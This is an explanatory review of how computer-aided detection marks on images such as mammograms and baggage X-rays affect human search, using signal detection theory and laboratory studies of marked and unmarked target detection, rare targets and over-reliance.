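# Machine-highlighted regions in human visual search: when they help detection and when they harm it

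## How people search images, and how an aid's effect is measured

In a visual search with machine highlighting, a person looks through an image for a target, such as a tumour in an X-ray, a weapon in a suitcase or a building in a satellite photograph, and a computer marks the places it rates as suspicious. For example, software might draw two boxes on a screening mammogram. If one of them encloses a cancer, the radiologist becomes more likely to find it. But if the cancer lies elsewhere in the breast, the boxes draw attention to two harmless patches of tissue, and the radiologist may do worse than without them. Whether the software helps on balance depends on how often each case occurs and how large each effect is.

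The detector in such a pair is the *aid*, and any visible sign it uses to point to a place is a *mark*. In medicine the software is called computer-aided detection, or CAD, and it developed in the 1990s around mammograms and lung images. Its marks are circles, boxes, arrows or small symbols, and their form had hardly changed in twenty years when *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviewed them. This is *hard highlighting*, in which a region is marked only if its score passes a threshold. Searching X-rays of packed bags at airports is a similar task. Software for aerial and satellite images follows a different tradition, which comes from map-making. It colours each pixel by its most likely class (river, farmland, city), and some versions fade the colour towards white where the classification is doubtful. Kneusel and Mozer proposed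 a similar grading for search, called *soft highlighting*, in which a region's visual prominence rises with the aid's confidence. In a satellite photograph, for example, the places most likely to contain a target keep strong colour while the rest goes grey.

### How a search runs

The eyes pause about four times a second. Each pause is a fixation, and the functional visual field is the area around it in which a person could identify the target. This field shrinks when the target is small or the background is cluttered. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe argue in *Normal blindness* (2022) that people do not fully process even this area. In their example, a standard laboratory search for a letter T among Ls, perhaps 17 letters fall inside the field during a fixation of 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 40 to 50 letters a second, the highest rate anyone would propose, a person processes 8 to 12 of them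 before the eyes move on. At a more plausible 20 a second, the person processes four or five.

So the visual system has to choose what to attend to, and both an item's prominence and knowledge of the target guide that choice. A bright or oddly coloured item attracts attention whatever the task, while someone looking for small white nodules attends to small white things. Knowledge of the target can also steer attention away from something important. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and only four reported the picture of a gorilla that the researchers had put into one of the scans. A mark such as a box guides attention in both ways, because it is conspicuous and indicates where a target might be.

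Researchers disagree about how well people remember where they have already looked. Horowitz and Wolfe claimed in 1998 that visual search has no memory, because moving all the letters to random new places during a search did not raise the search time per letter. Kornbrot (2004) reanalysed the problem and found that the shuffling made error rates and total search time much worse, which it shouldn't if searchers kept no record. The record is probably poor. Wolfe suspects that radiologists who scroll through three-dimensional scans overestimate how much of the volume they have covered.

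Finally, the searcher has to decide when to stop. An image without a target has no natural end point, so people give up once the search has gone on long enough. This limit, called the *quitting threshold*, can be low. Radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before concluding that it contains no lesion, according to eye-tracking work cited in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* (2025).

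A target can therefore be missed at several points, and Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye tracking in 1978 to tell them apart. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader examines the spot at length but doesn't report it. Wolfe reports the traditional finding that the three occur about equally often in bone, breast and lung images. Later estimates for mammography fit reasonably well: radiologists never searched the relevant area in 24% to 36% of misses, and *Errors in visual search*, by Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, cites an estimate that perhaps 70% of missed lesions were visible enough to attract attention. Gaze time is only an indirect measure of what the reader was thinking, so the half-second cutoff is a convention. The distinction still matters for an aid, because a box can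 correct a search error just by drawing the eyes to the right place, but to correct a decision error it has to change the judgement of a reader who has already examined the spot.

Some misses happen by chance. Li and colleagues showed people each display of Ts and Ls twice. Someone who misses 10% of targets at random should miss the same target both times in only 1% of cases. If the misses depend on the particular display, that figure should approach 10%. With white letters on plain grey, the misses were almost entirely random. When the letters varied in contrast on a noisy background, meant to resemble the texture of a mammogram, some misses were random and others repeatable, and the faintest targets produced more of the repeatable ones. A prompt to look again should recover many random misses but will probably help less with targets that the same person tends to miss repeatedly.

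### Scoring an aid

Suppose a reader judges 200 images, half of which contain a target. Calling a target-present image "present" is a *hit*, calling it "absent" is a *miss*, and calling a target-free image "present" is a *false alarm*. The figures below are invented to illustrate the standard calculations.

| Reader | Hits (of 100) | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | d' | Criterion | AUC |
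|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80 | 20 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| No aid, stricter | 66 | 34 | 10 | 1.69 | +0.43 | 0.88 |
| Aid A | 90 | 10 | 34 | 1.69 | −0.43 | 0.88 |
| Aid B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The sensitivity index, d', measures how far apart the reader perceives targets and non-targets to be. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The *criterion* measures how much evidence the reader wants before saying "present". It equals −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], so zero means no bias and a positive value means a bias towards "absent". As the same reader moves from a very strict criterion to a very lax one, hits and false alarms rise together, tracing the receiver operating characteristic curve. A greater area under this curve (AUC) means better discrimination, according to Merck Manuals'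 *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results*. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The values in the table follow from d', assuming that the evidence for targets and for non-targets has the same bell-shaped spread.

Aids A and B produce the same 90 hits. Only B has improved the reader's ability to tell targets from non-targets. A has made the reader readier to say "present", and the reader could have had those ten extra hits without any software, by calling more of the doubtful cases. Real interventions have had this result. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told observers that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials they had correctly rejected. The observers then found more targets and raised more false alarms. That may be a good bargain in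 cancer screening, where a miss usually costs more than a needless recall. It isn't better detection, though, and a study that reports only hits cannot tell the two apart. (Medical papers add a trap of vocabulary here: their "sensitivity" is the hit rate, while psychologists generally mean d'.)

An overall score can also hide a drop in detection of the targets an aid leaves unmarked. Suppose an aid marks 80 of 100 targets, and a reader working alone finds 80% of both groups, which is 64 of the marked targets and 16 of the unmarked. With the marks on screen, the reader finds 74 of the marked targets and 10 of the unmarked. The total rises from 80 to 84, but detection of unmarked targets falls from 80% to 50%. This drop is the *unmarked-target cost*. If the reader's hit rates for marked and unmarked targets stayed the same with an aid that marked only 60 of the 100, the expected total would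 be about 76, which is worse than working alone. Predicting how a different aid would perform therefore requires the two hit rates separately.

In a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, described by Kneusel and Mozer, circles on chest X-rays helped radiology residents tell tumours from other things inside the circled region but made them worse at detecting tumours outside it. To measure an aid's effect on unmarked targets, researchers should compare how well people detect those same targets with and without the aid. Comparing unmarked targets with marked ones would mislead, because a detector tends to miss the faint and unusual cases that people also find hard.

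Location also matters in scoring. If a study scores whole images, a reader who calls a mammogram suspicious because of a box around harmless tissue, and overlooks the cancer two centimetres away, gets a hit. Wolfe gives the example of a specialist who correctly marks one group of cells on a cervical smear, misses another and wrongly marks a third, which makes a hit, a miss and a false alarm on one slide. Variants of the AUC for such "free-response" tasks count correct and incorrect locations. Tests should also include target-free images, since false marks can produce false alarms there.

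### Rare targets

The share of images that contain a target, called the *prevalence*, changes how people search. It is one half in most laboratory searches, but in breast screening only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images with overlapping objects, like luggage X-rays. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) report in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* that the volunteers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is the *low-prevalence effect*. It differs from the *vigilance decrement* in classic watch-keeping, where signals are brief and detection declines as the watch goes on, because the volunteers could look for as long as they liked.

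Specialists show the effect in their own clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the daily work of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the whole set in a laboratory session, at 50% prevalence, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though chance could explain that difference. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The clinic and laboratory differ in more than prevalence, and the design can't remove that problem, because radiologists would notice immediately if half the patients in their clinic had cancer. The mammograms also came with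 CAD overlays, so the radiologists were not reading unaided.

Researchers have proposed two causes. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner (a lower quitting threshold). They may also want more evidence before they call a doubtful item a target (a stricter criterion, like that of the second reader in the table). Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that both occur. When they varied prevalence, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed, but d' did not. To separate the causes, Peltier and Becker reason that a higher quitting threshold should bring slower answers and more hits, whereas a looser criterion should bring more false alarms. Among their 141 students, those who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better on rare targets (a correlation of 0.79,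 with accuracy counted as hits minus false alarms). *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), a study of dynamic search, disputes the early-quitting account and attributes the effect to a change in how strongly an item must stand out before people look at it.

The best evidence on the criterion is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026). It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect, and d' showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The analysis did not cover search times, so it does not show how much of the shift comes from people ending their searches early, which also reduces hits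 and so raises the measured criterion.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger by about one standard deviation when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right than when they said nothing, though the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Feedback probably teaches people how rare targets are, because it keeps confirming that "absent" was correct. In one experiment on road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Radiologists and baggage screeners seldom learn promptly what they missed, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how much prevalence affects them.

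The size of the pooled effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the effect seems reliable. However, most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, and few fell below 1%, where cancer screening operates. In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any single sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. So a radiologist who finds cancers every month may still rarely see a particular sign.

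## What theory predicts when a person and an imperfect detector search together

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with an aid has two sources of evidence, the image and the aid's output. Signal detection theory, the framework behind d' and the criterion, predicts the best possible performance from combining them. By comparing actual performance with that prediction, researchers can tell whether an aid provides too little information or people use it badly.

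### The ideal combination

Suppose that the reader and the aid each score every case for how suspicious it is, and that the average target scores d' standard deviations above the average non-target. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a harmless shadow that fools the reader is no more likely than any other to fool the aid. The ideal user multiplies each score by the d' of its source, adds the two products and compares the total with a criterion. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the sensitivity of the combination:

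d' of the pair = √(d' of the reader² + d' of the aid²)

The formula follows from the weighting. The gap between the average target total and the average non-target total equals the sum of the two squared d' values, and the standard deviation of the totals equals the square root of that sum. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the combined d', which is the same square root. If reader and aid both have a d' of 2.0, their combined d' is 2.83. In a test where half the images contain a target, this raises an unbiased user's accuracy from 84% to 92%, which halves the errors. The weights needn't be exact. For d' values of 3.0 and 2.0, the ideal weights give 3.61 and a plain average of the two scores gives 3.54.

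In practice the person and the detector usually examine the same pixels, and dense tissue that hides a tumour from one will often hide it from the other. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) gives a formula for teams whose members make correlated errors. For two equally good members, the team's d' is one member's d' times √(2/(1+ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two members with a d' of 2.0 reach 2.53 if ρ is 0.25 and 2.31 if it is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the second member adds nothing. Kneusel and Mozer warn that highlighting is unlikely to help people whose misses coincide with the classifier's. Their own simulated classifiers avoid this problem because the score depends only on whether an item is a target and not on how it looks, so experiments with such aids test a favourable case.

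*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independence matters when targets are rare. In it, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. But if the system's flag only repeats the evidence behind the doctor's, the probability stays at 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the second flag as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

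Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In their model, the person and the aid draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the aid's clues that the person already has. With little overlap, even a person who makes this mistake gains from the aid. With moderate overlap, a weak aid makes that person less accurate, and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, the best choice is always either the person alone or the aid alone. The model is about estimating a quantity, so the exact boundaries between these cases don't carry over to yes-or-no searches.

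A user who knew how reliable the aid was, and how far its evidence overlapped with their own, would never do worse on average for seeing its output, because they could always ignore it. Amin and colleagues express the actual gain as the value of the aid's new information minus a penalty for misusing it, so any net harm must come from how people use the aid. Giving it the wrong weight is enough to cause harm. In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a user who trusts a weak aid too much does worse than they would alone, and a user who trusts an excellent aid too little does worse than the aid alone.

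In visual search, a box drawn on an X-ray changes where a person looks, and so what evidence they collect. Even someone who weighs the marks perfectly may have looked too little at the rest of the image. Meyer and Kuchar's analysis does not include this error because it assumes that an alert leaves the person's own evidence unchanged, which is reasonable for a warning light beside a gauge.

Even an ideal user will miss more of the targets that the aid leaves unmarked than they would when searching alone. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives formulas that can be used to calculate how many more. If the reader and the aid each have a d' of 2.0, half the cases contain a target, and misses and false alarms count equally, the reader alone finds 84% of targets. With an unbiased aid that answers only yes or no, the ideal reader needs less evidence to report a target after a yes and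 more after a no, and so finds 97% of the marked targets and 57% of the unmarked ones. Overall hits still rise from 84% to 90%, and false alarms fall from 16% to 10%. An increase in misses among unmarked targets therefore indicates misuse only if it is larger than the aid's accuracy justifies.

### What a threshold throws away

The pair in that example reaches a d' of about 2.6 rather than 2.83, because the aid reports only which side of a threshold its score fell on. Meyer and Kuchar fitted a simple formula for the highest d' possible with such an aid. It subtracts 0.3 times the product of the two d' values before taking the square root, which gives 2.61 here. The gain is smaller still when the reader and the aid differ in ability. A reader with a d' of 1.0 can reach only about 1.08 with an aid at 0.5. With an aid at 2.0, the pair reaches about 2.06, barely better than the aid alone.

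Kneusel and Mozer's simulated classifier shows what a box discards item by item. It gives each item a confidence r between 0 and 1. For targets, the program draws r from the distribution Beta(θ,1), which leans towards 1, and for other items from Beta(1,θ), its mirror image. The parameter θ sets the quality of the classifier: at θ = 1 both distributions are flat and r means nothing, and as θ grows they separate. Dividing the first density by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a target than a non-target receives that confidence:

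likelihood ratio = (r / (1 − r))^(θ − 1)

In a display of 100 items with 10 targets, the odds that an item is a target are 1 to 9 before the aid gives any information. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. When θ = 1.74, which Kneusel and Mozer list as a d' of 1.00, drawing a box around every item with a confidence above 0.5 encloses about 70% of the targets and 30% of the other items. The likelihood ratio for a box is therefore always 0.70/0.30, or 2.33.

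| Confidence r | Likelihood ratio from r | Target probability from r | Hard highlighting | Target probability from the box or its absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 2% | no box | 5% |
| 0.45 | 0.86 | 9% | no box | 5% |
| 0.55 | 1.16 | 11% | box | 21% |
| 0.90 | 5.08 | 36% | box | 21% |

Items with confidence r of 0.45 and 0.55 are nearly equally likely to be targets, but only the second gets a box. Items at 0.55 and 0.90 get identical boxes, although the second is three times as likely to be a target. Over the whole display, the graded scores have an AUC of about 0.78 and the boxes 0.70. A searcher with graded marks could start with the strongest and work down, whereas one with boxes has about 34 to inspect in no particular order, seven of which hold targets. An item with an r of 0.90 has a 36% chance of being a target in the table, because targets are outnumbered nine to one,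 so r is not the probability of a target.

Grading highlights by the model's confidence is useful only if that confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a theoretical analysis, shows that a less accurate AI model can help its user more than a more accurate one if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The user loses that information when a threshold determines only whether each region is highlighted.

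Kneusel and Mozer knew of only one other comparison of graded and all-or-none marks, by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, who simulated both in a small search task. Each display had six items and at most one target. Every item received a random visual signal, higher on average for the target, and an independent aid signal. In the graded condition, the program added the two signals. In the thresholded condition, it first replaced the aid signal with zero if it was below the threshold or a fixed value if above. The simulated observer answered "present" if the largest of the six totals exceeded a criterion.

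With 10,000 trials per condition, the receiver operating characteristic curve for graded marks lay above the one for thresholded marks at all three signal strengths shown. This is expected of an observer who adds the signals without error and whose two sources are independent. The result does not show whether people can read a shade of colour as a quantity and add it to what they see, which has to be tested in experiments.

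### Why most marks are false when targets are rare

When cancer is rare, most of an aid's marks can be false even if it misses no cancers. Suppose a screening service reads 1,000 images, five of which contain one cancer each. The aid marks all five cancers and makes an average of 0.5 false marks per image. The radiologist then has to dismiss 500 false marks to find five true ones, and the positive predictive value is 5 in 505, or about 1%.

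Kneusel and Mozer's satellite classifier, which looked for fast-food restaurants, had the same problem on a smaller scale. It wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the target-free patches in its test set. But each photograph contains many patches, and at a threshold of 0.5 the software drew an average of six boxes per image, although no image contained more than one restaurant.

A stricter threshold removes both false and true marks. For example, an aid with a d' of about 2.5 might classify each of the same 1,000 images as a whole. At a lenient setting, it would mark 95% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy images, and about 2% of its marks would be correct. At a strict setting, it would mark 48% of the cancers and 0.5% of the healthy images. About a third of its marks would then be correct, but more than half the cancers would have no mark, and the searcher may overlook them because they are unmarked.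 Moving the threshold reduces either false marks or unmarked cancers but increases the other, so reducing both requires an aid that discriminates better.

Graded marks don't remove the problem either. With the classifier in the table, a confidence of 0.90 meant a 36% chance of a target when 10 items in 100 were targets. When only 5 in 1,000 are targets, the same confidence means a 2.5% chance. The searcher can still use the grading to decide which places to inspect first, but even the strongest marks will usually be wrong.

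Marks that are right 1% of the time can still be worth inspecting. How much further evidence the reader should require before acting on a mark depends on the odds and on how harmful each kind of error is. If the odds are 100 to 1 against cancer and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the appearance of the marked area should be at least 100 times likelier for a cancer than for healthy tissue. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, five times likelier is enough. Readers can get this independent evidence by looking at the marked area themselves, as the second flag provides it in the rare-disease example, but not if they have stopped inspecting marks because nearly all of them have been false.

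### How far people fall below the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the gap with 113 participants in three experiments. Each image was a square of blue and orange dots, 52% of one colour and 48% of the other, and participants had to say which colour dominated. A cover story described the images as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test, which made the aid's evidence independent of the participants' own. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time (d' = 3.0), and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

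The aid raised d' by 0.54 on average. Bartlett and McCarley then compared this result with predictions for seven strategies, calculated from each participant's unaided performance. A positive number in the table means the strategy would have done better than the participants did.

| Strategy | Rule | Predicted minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Add both strengths of evidence, each weighted by its d' | +1.00 |
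| Equal weighting | Average the two strengths of evidence | +0.92 |
| Ideal criterion shift | Demand less evidence when the aid says yes and more when it says no, by the ideal amounts | +0.69 |
| Either says yes | Answer yes unless both say no | +0.46 |
| Better party decides | Always follow whichever party is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
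| Coin flip | In a disagreement, follow the aid half the time | −0.27 |

The aid alone was right 93% of the time, and participants using it were right about 90% of the time. They would have done better by following whichever was more sensitive, usually the aid, on every trial. The probability-matching model came closest to predicting their sensitivity (d'), and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it to roughly predict how an aid will perform in use. Participants probably weren't matching probabilities, though, because the model predicts much larger shifts in criterion than they made.

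Two other accounts fitted the choices about equally well. In one, people shift their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. In the other, each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate, and these rates are spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first because it attributes a consistent habit to everyone and agrees with older findings that people adjust their criteria too little. The difference matters for design because someone who shifts a criterion overrides the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at a fixed rate does so however strong their evidence is.

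One result counts against the theoretical case for graded marks. In two of the three experiments, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a number, as in "Orange 2.14"; in the third it gave only the colour. The gains in d' were 0.48 and 0.58 with the number and 0.55 without it, so participants seem to have ignored the number. They had been told that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how the numbers were distributed. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, later tried other formats and again found no effect on how people used the aid. In these studies, however, people judged a single pattern and did not have to search for anything. A graded mark on a large image could still help by guiding the eyes, even if people never combine its value with their own evidence.

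In a more realistic search task, people made even poorer use of the aid. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in colour X-rays of bags, with a text message from an aid that was again right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip strategy, and it changed little when the experimenters varied the timing of the message, certainty about the target or its prevalence. The message gave no location, so it could affect participants' verdicts but not direct their search. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similar inefficiency when people judge faces.

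As an aid becomes more reliable, the gap between people's performance and the ideal widens. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and the two better ones improved discrimination. According to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), people come closer to the ideal as the aid gets worse because the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. In both conditions, people relied on the aid less than they should have. A designer who improves a detector can therefore expect only part of the improvement to appear in its users' decisions.

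Besides trusting the aid too little, people struggle to tell its good advice from its bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and lesion detection during colonoscopy. When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Treating those figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d' of only about 0.4 for recognising correct advice. A general appeal to trust the aid more would raise both rates.

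Berger and colleagues propose a method in which the user doesn't have to weigh the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In their calculations, this was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people the advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The method also assumes verdicts on whole cases. It can't be used with marks meant to guide the eyes during a search, because the searcher has to see them.

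People can combine evidence well. Sorkin reports experiments in which participants received estimates from 3 to 17 simulated teammates and gave those estimates close to the ideal weights. Some human teams in the same project had an efficiency of at least 0.8, measured as the square of their d' divided by the square of the ideal d'. By that measure, Bartlett and McCarley's participants reached roughly half. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the results differ, but the contrast suggests that how an aid presents its evidence, and what users know about the aid, can matter as much as the formula for combining that evidence.

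## Laboratory experiments with all-or-none marks

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested how marks affect where people look and which targets they find. Forty-seven untrained observers looked for a letter T among Ls in cloud-like noise while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. A simulated aid drew red circles around 75% of the targets and 10% of the Ls.

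When the letters were hard to find, observers detected 97% of the marked targets and 56% of the unmarked ones, compared with about 81% without an aid. The marks thus raised detection by 16 percentage points for marked targets and lowered it by 25 for unmarked ones. Because the aid marked three targets in four, total hits should have risen to about 87%, but d' rose only from 2.20 to 2.26. Applied to these averages, the formula for d' suggests that false alarms rose from roughly 9% to 13%. Most of the extra hits would then have come from a greater readiness to answer "present", as with Aid A in the earlier table. Ridley, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, quotes the researchers as calling the benefit for marked targets and the loss for unmarked ones roughly balanced.

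Eye tracking helped to explain why observers missed more unmarked targets with the aid on. They more often failed to fixate an unmarked target at all, which makes such a miss a search error. They spent about as long on each display as they did without the aid but covered less of it, because they spent so much of that time on the marked areas. The coverage result is less certain than the fixation result. Coverage is the share of the image that falls within the functional visual field of at least one fixation, and the difference between aided and unaided coverage depended on how large a field the researchers assumed.

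In a second experiment, the letters were easy to find but hard to identify, and the marks no longer made observers miss more unmarked targets. This is probably because observers could see every candidate without help, so a circle in one place did not stop them from checking the others. An aid may therefore do less harm on images where suspicious places are easy to see but hard to judge.

### How much an aid has to mark

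The first experiment gives a rough break-even point. Suppose that an aid marks a share m of the targets and that people go on finding 97% of the marked ones and 56% of the rest. Total hits with and without the aid are equal when

0.97m + 0.56(1 − m) = 0.81

The solution is m = 0.25/0.41, or about 0.61. An aid that marked fewer than about 61% of targets would lower total hits.

But the two rates may change. People who learn that an aid often fails have a reason to search the rest of the image more carefully, which would raise the 56%. They may also become more sceptical of its marks, which could lower the 97%. Real detectors, though, tend to miss faint targets, so their users might find fewer than 56% of the targets they leave unmarked.

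*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) tested whether people adjust to how accurate the marks are. The researchers analysed data from 163 people in this preregistered experiment, most of whom took part online. Participants searched for a T among twelve letters, behind noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, every display with a T had one red circle, which enclosed the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Half of these two groups' displays without a T had a circle around an L. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the circles were.

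| | No marks | 25% of targets marked | 75% of targets marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Marked targets found | – | 84% | 89% |
| Unmarked targets found | – | 62% | 42% |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.53 | 2.87 |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, circle shown | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, no circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

The accurate aid improved discrimination overall, but people using it found only 42% of the targets it failed to mark. With the inaccurate aid, they found 62% of unmarked targets, almost the same as without marks, and the apparent gain in d' with this aid could be chance. If people had found marked and unmarked targets at the same rates as with the accurate aid (89% and 42%) when only a quarter of targets were marked, they would have found 54% of all targets, nine points fewer than with no aid. They actually found 67%.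 The 61% from the earlier experiment is therefore specific to one aid and the habits its users formed with it, and designers shouldn't treat it as a general minimum.

Part of the adjustment was sensible. Once a searcher has seen that the circle encloses an L, the chance that a T is somewhere else is 20% with the accurate aid and 43% with the inaccurate one, compared with 33% for a display taken at random. Participants' estimates were close, at 23% and 37%. (I calculated the chances from the numbers of displays. Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all the displays with a circle.)

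Signal detection theory can roughly estimate how much those odds should matter. The calculation here treats the display as a single piece of evidence and assumes a searcher with a d' of 2.12 who finds 63% of targets unaided. If that searcher changed only their criterion, by the ideal amount, they would find about 50% of unmarked targets with the accurate aid and about 70% with the inaccurate one. The observed rates were 42% and 62%, each about eight points lower. On this calculation, most of the drop with the accurate aid was justified, and the inaccurate aid may have slightly impaired detection of unmarked targets, an effect hidden by the comparison with the unaided group.

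The response times suggest that people also stopped searching sooner. With the accurate aid, they answered "absent" almost a second faster than the unaided group even when no circle appeared, and another quarter of a second faster when a false circle appeared. Most of the speedup was therefore a general habit, but the extra quarter of a second was a reaction to the circle itself, since nobody could know before a display appeared whether it would have one. The inaccurate aid produced neither effect. Drew and colleagues had found no such speedup, although their displays could have several marks, which makes the times harder to compare.

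People also stop searching too soon in other circumstances. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes a second easier to miss. The original explanation was that searchers stop too early after the first find. Tests of this explanation have given mixed results, but Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, report evidence for it from searches for faint faces hidden in photographs of natural scenes. A false circle is a different trigger for stopping early, because the searcher has found nothing.

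The habit forms quickly. In the first 30 trials of the main experiment, the group with the accurate aid found only 48% of the unmarked targets, while the unaided group found 65%. Moher and colleagues interpret this exploratory result as a sign of fast learning. By then, each person had encountered only two or three unmarked targets, though they had also done 50 practice trials with feedback. They may instead have expected a red circle to be right.

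### Rare cancers and over-reliance

A third of those displays held a target, a far higher proportion than in cancer screening. Russell and Kunar (2012), in *Colour and spatial cueing in low-prevalence visual search*, put the T in only 2% of displays. People again missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones, and marks had similar effects when targets were common. However, most people did the common-target version after a long run of rare targets, and may have kept the habits they formed during that run.

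Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) moved the task to medical images in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. They pasted real cancers onto normal mammograms and trained volunteers to recognise them. Each of the five experiments had 24 participants. In the experiments with an aid, a red box enclosed 60% of the cancers, another 20% were on images with the box somewhere else, and the remaining 20% were on images with no box. About a quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box. When cancers appeared in 2% of images, only about one box in twenty enclosed one.

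The table shows the percentage of cancers missed. The unaided figures come from separate groups of volunteers. The last column weights the three aided conditions by how often they occurred.

| Search task | No aid | Cancer in box | Box elsewhere | No box | Total with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, in 2% of images | 10.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| One known cancer, in 50% of images | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
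| Eight kinds of mass, cancers in 2% of images | 20.0 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Eight kinds of mass, a mass in 50% of images | 8.5 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 8.0 |

When volunteers used the aid to search for a single cancer that was rare, they missed 25.8% of the cancers on images with no box and 14.8% on images with a box in the wrong place. The group that never had an aid missed 10.2%. This was significantly lower than 25.8%, but the difference from 14.8% could easily be chance. Volunteers missed 11.5% of all the cancers with the aid and 10.2% without it, so the aid gave no overall benefit.

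The odds of cancer again account for some of the pattern. In this design, 2% of all images contained a cancer, compared with about 1.7% of images where the box enclosed only normal tissue and about 0.5% of images with no box. Volunteers also dismissed cancer-free images fastest when there was no box. In the 2024 letter experiment, by contrast, people answered faster with a false circle than with no circle. The absence of a circle in that experiment meant that there was no target, but people had not worked this out. When asked afterwards, those with the accurate aid put the chance of a target without a circle at 18%. The mammogram volunteers had up to 5,000 images in which to learn what an absent box meant.

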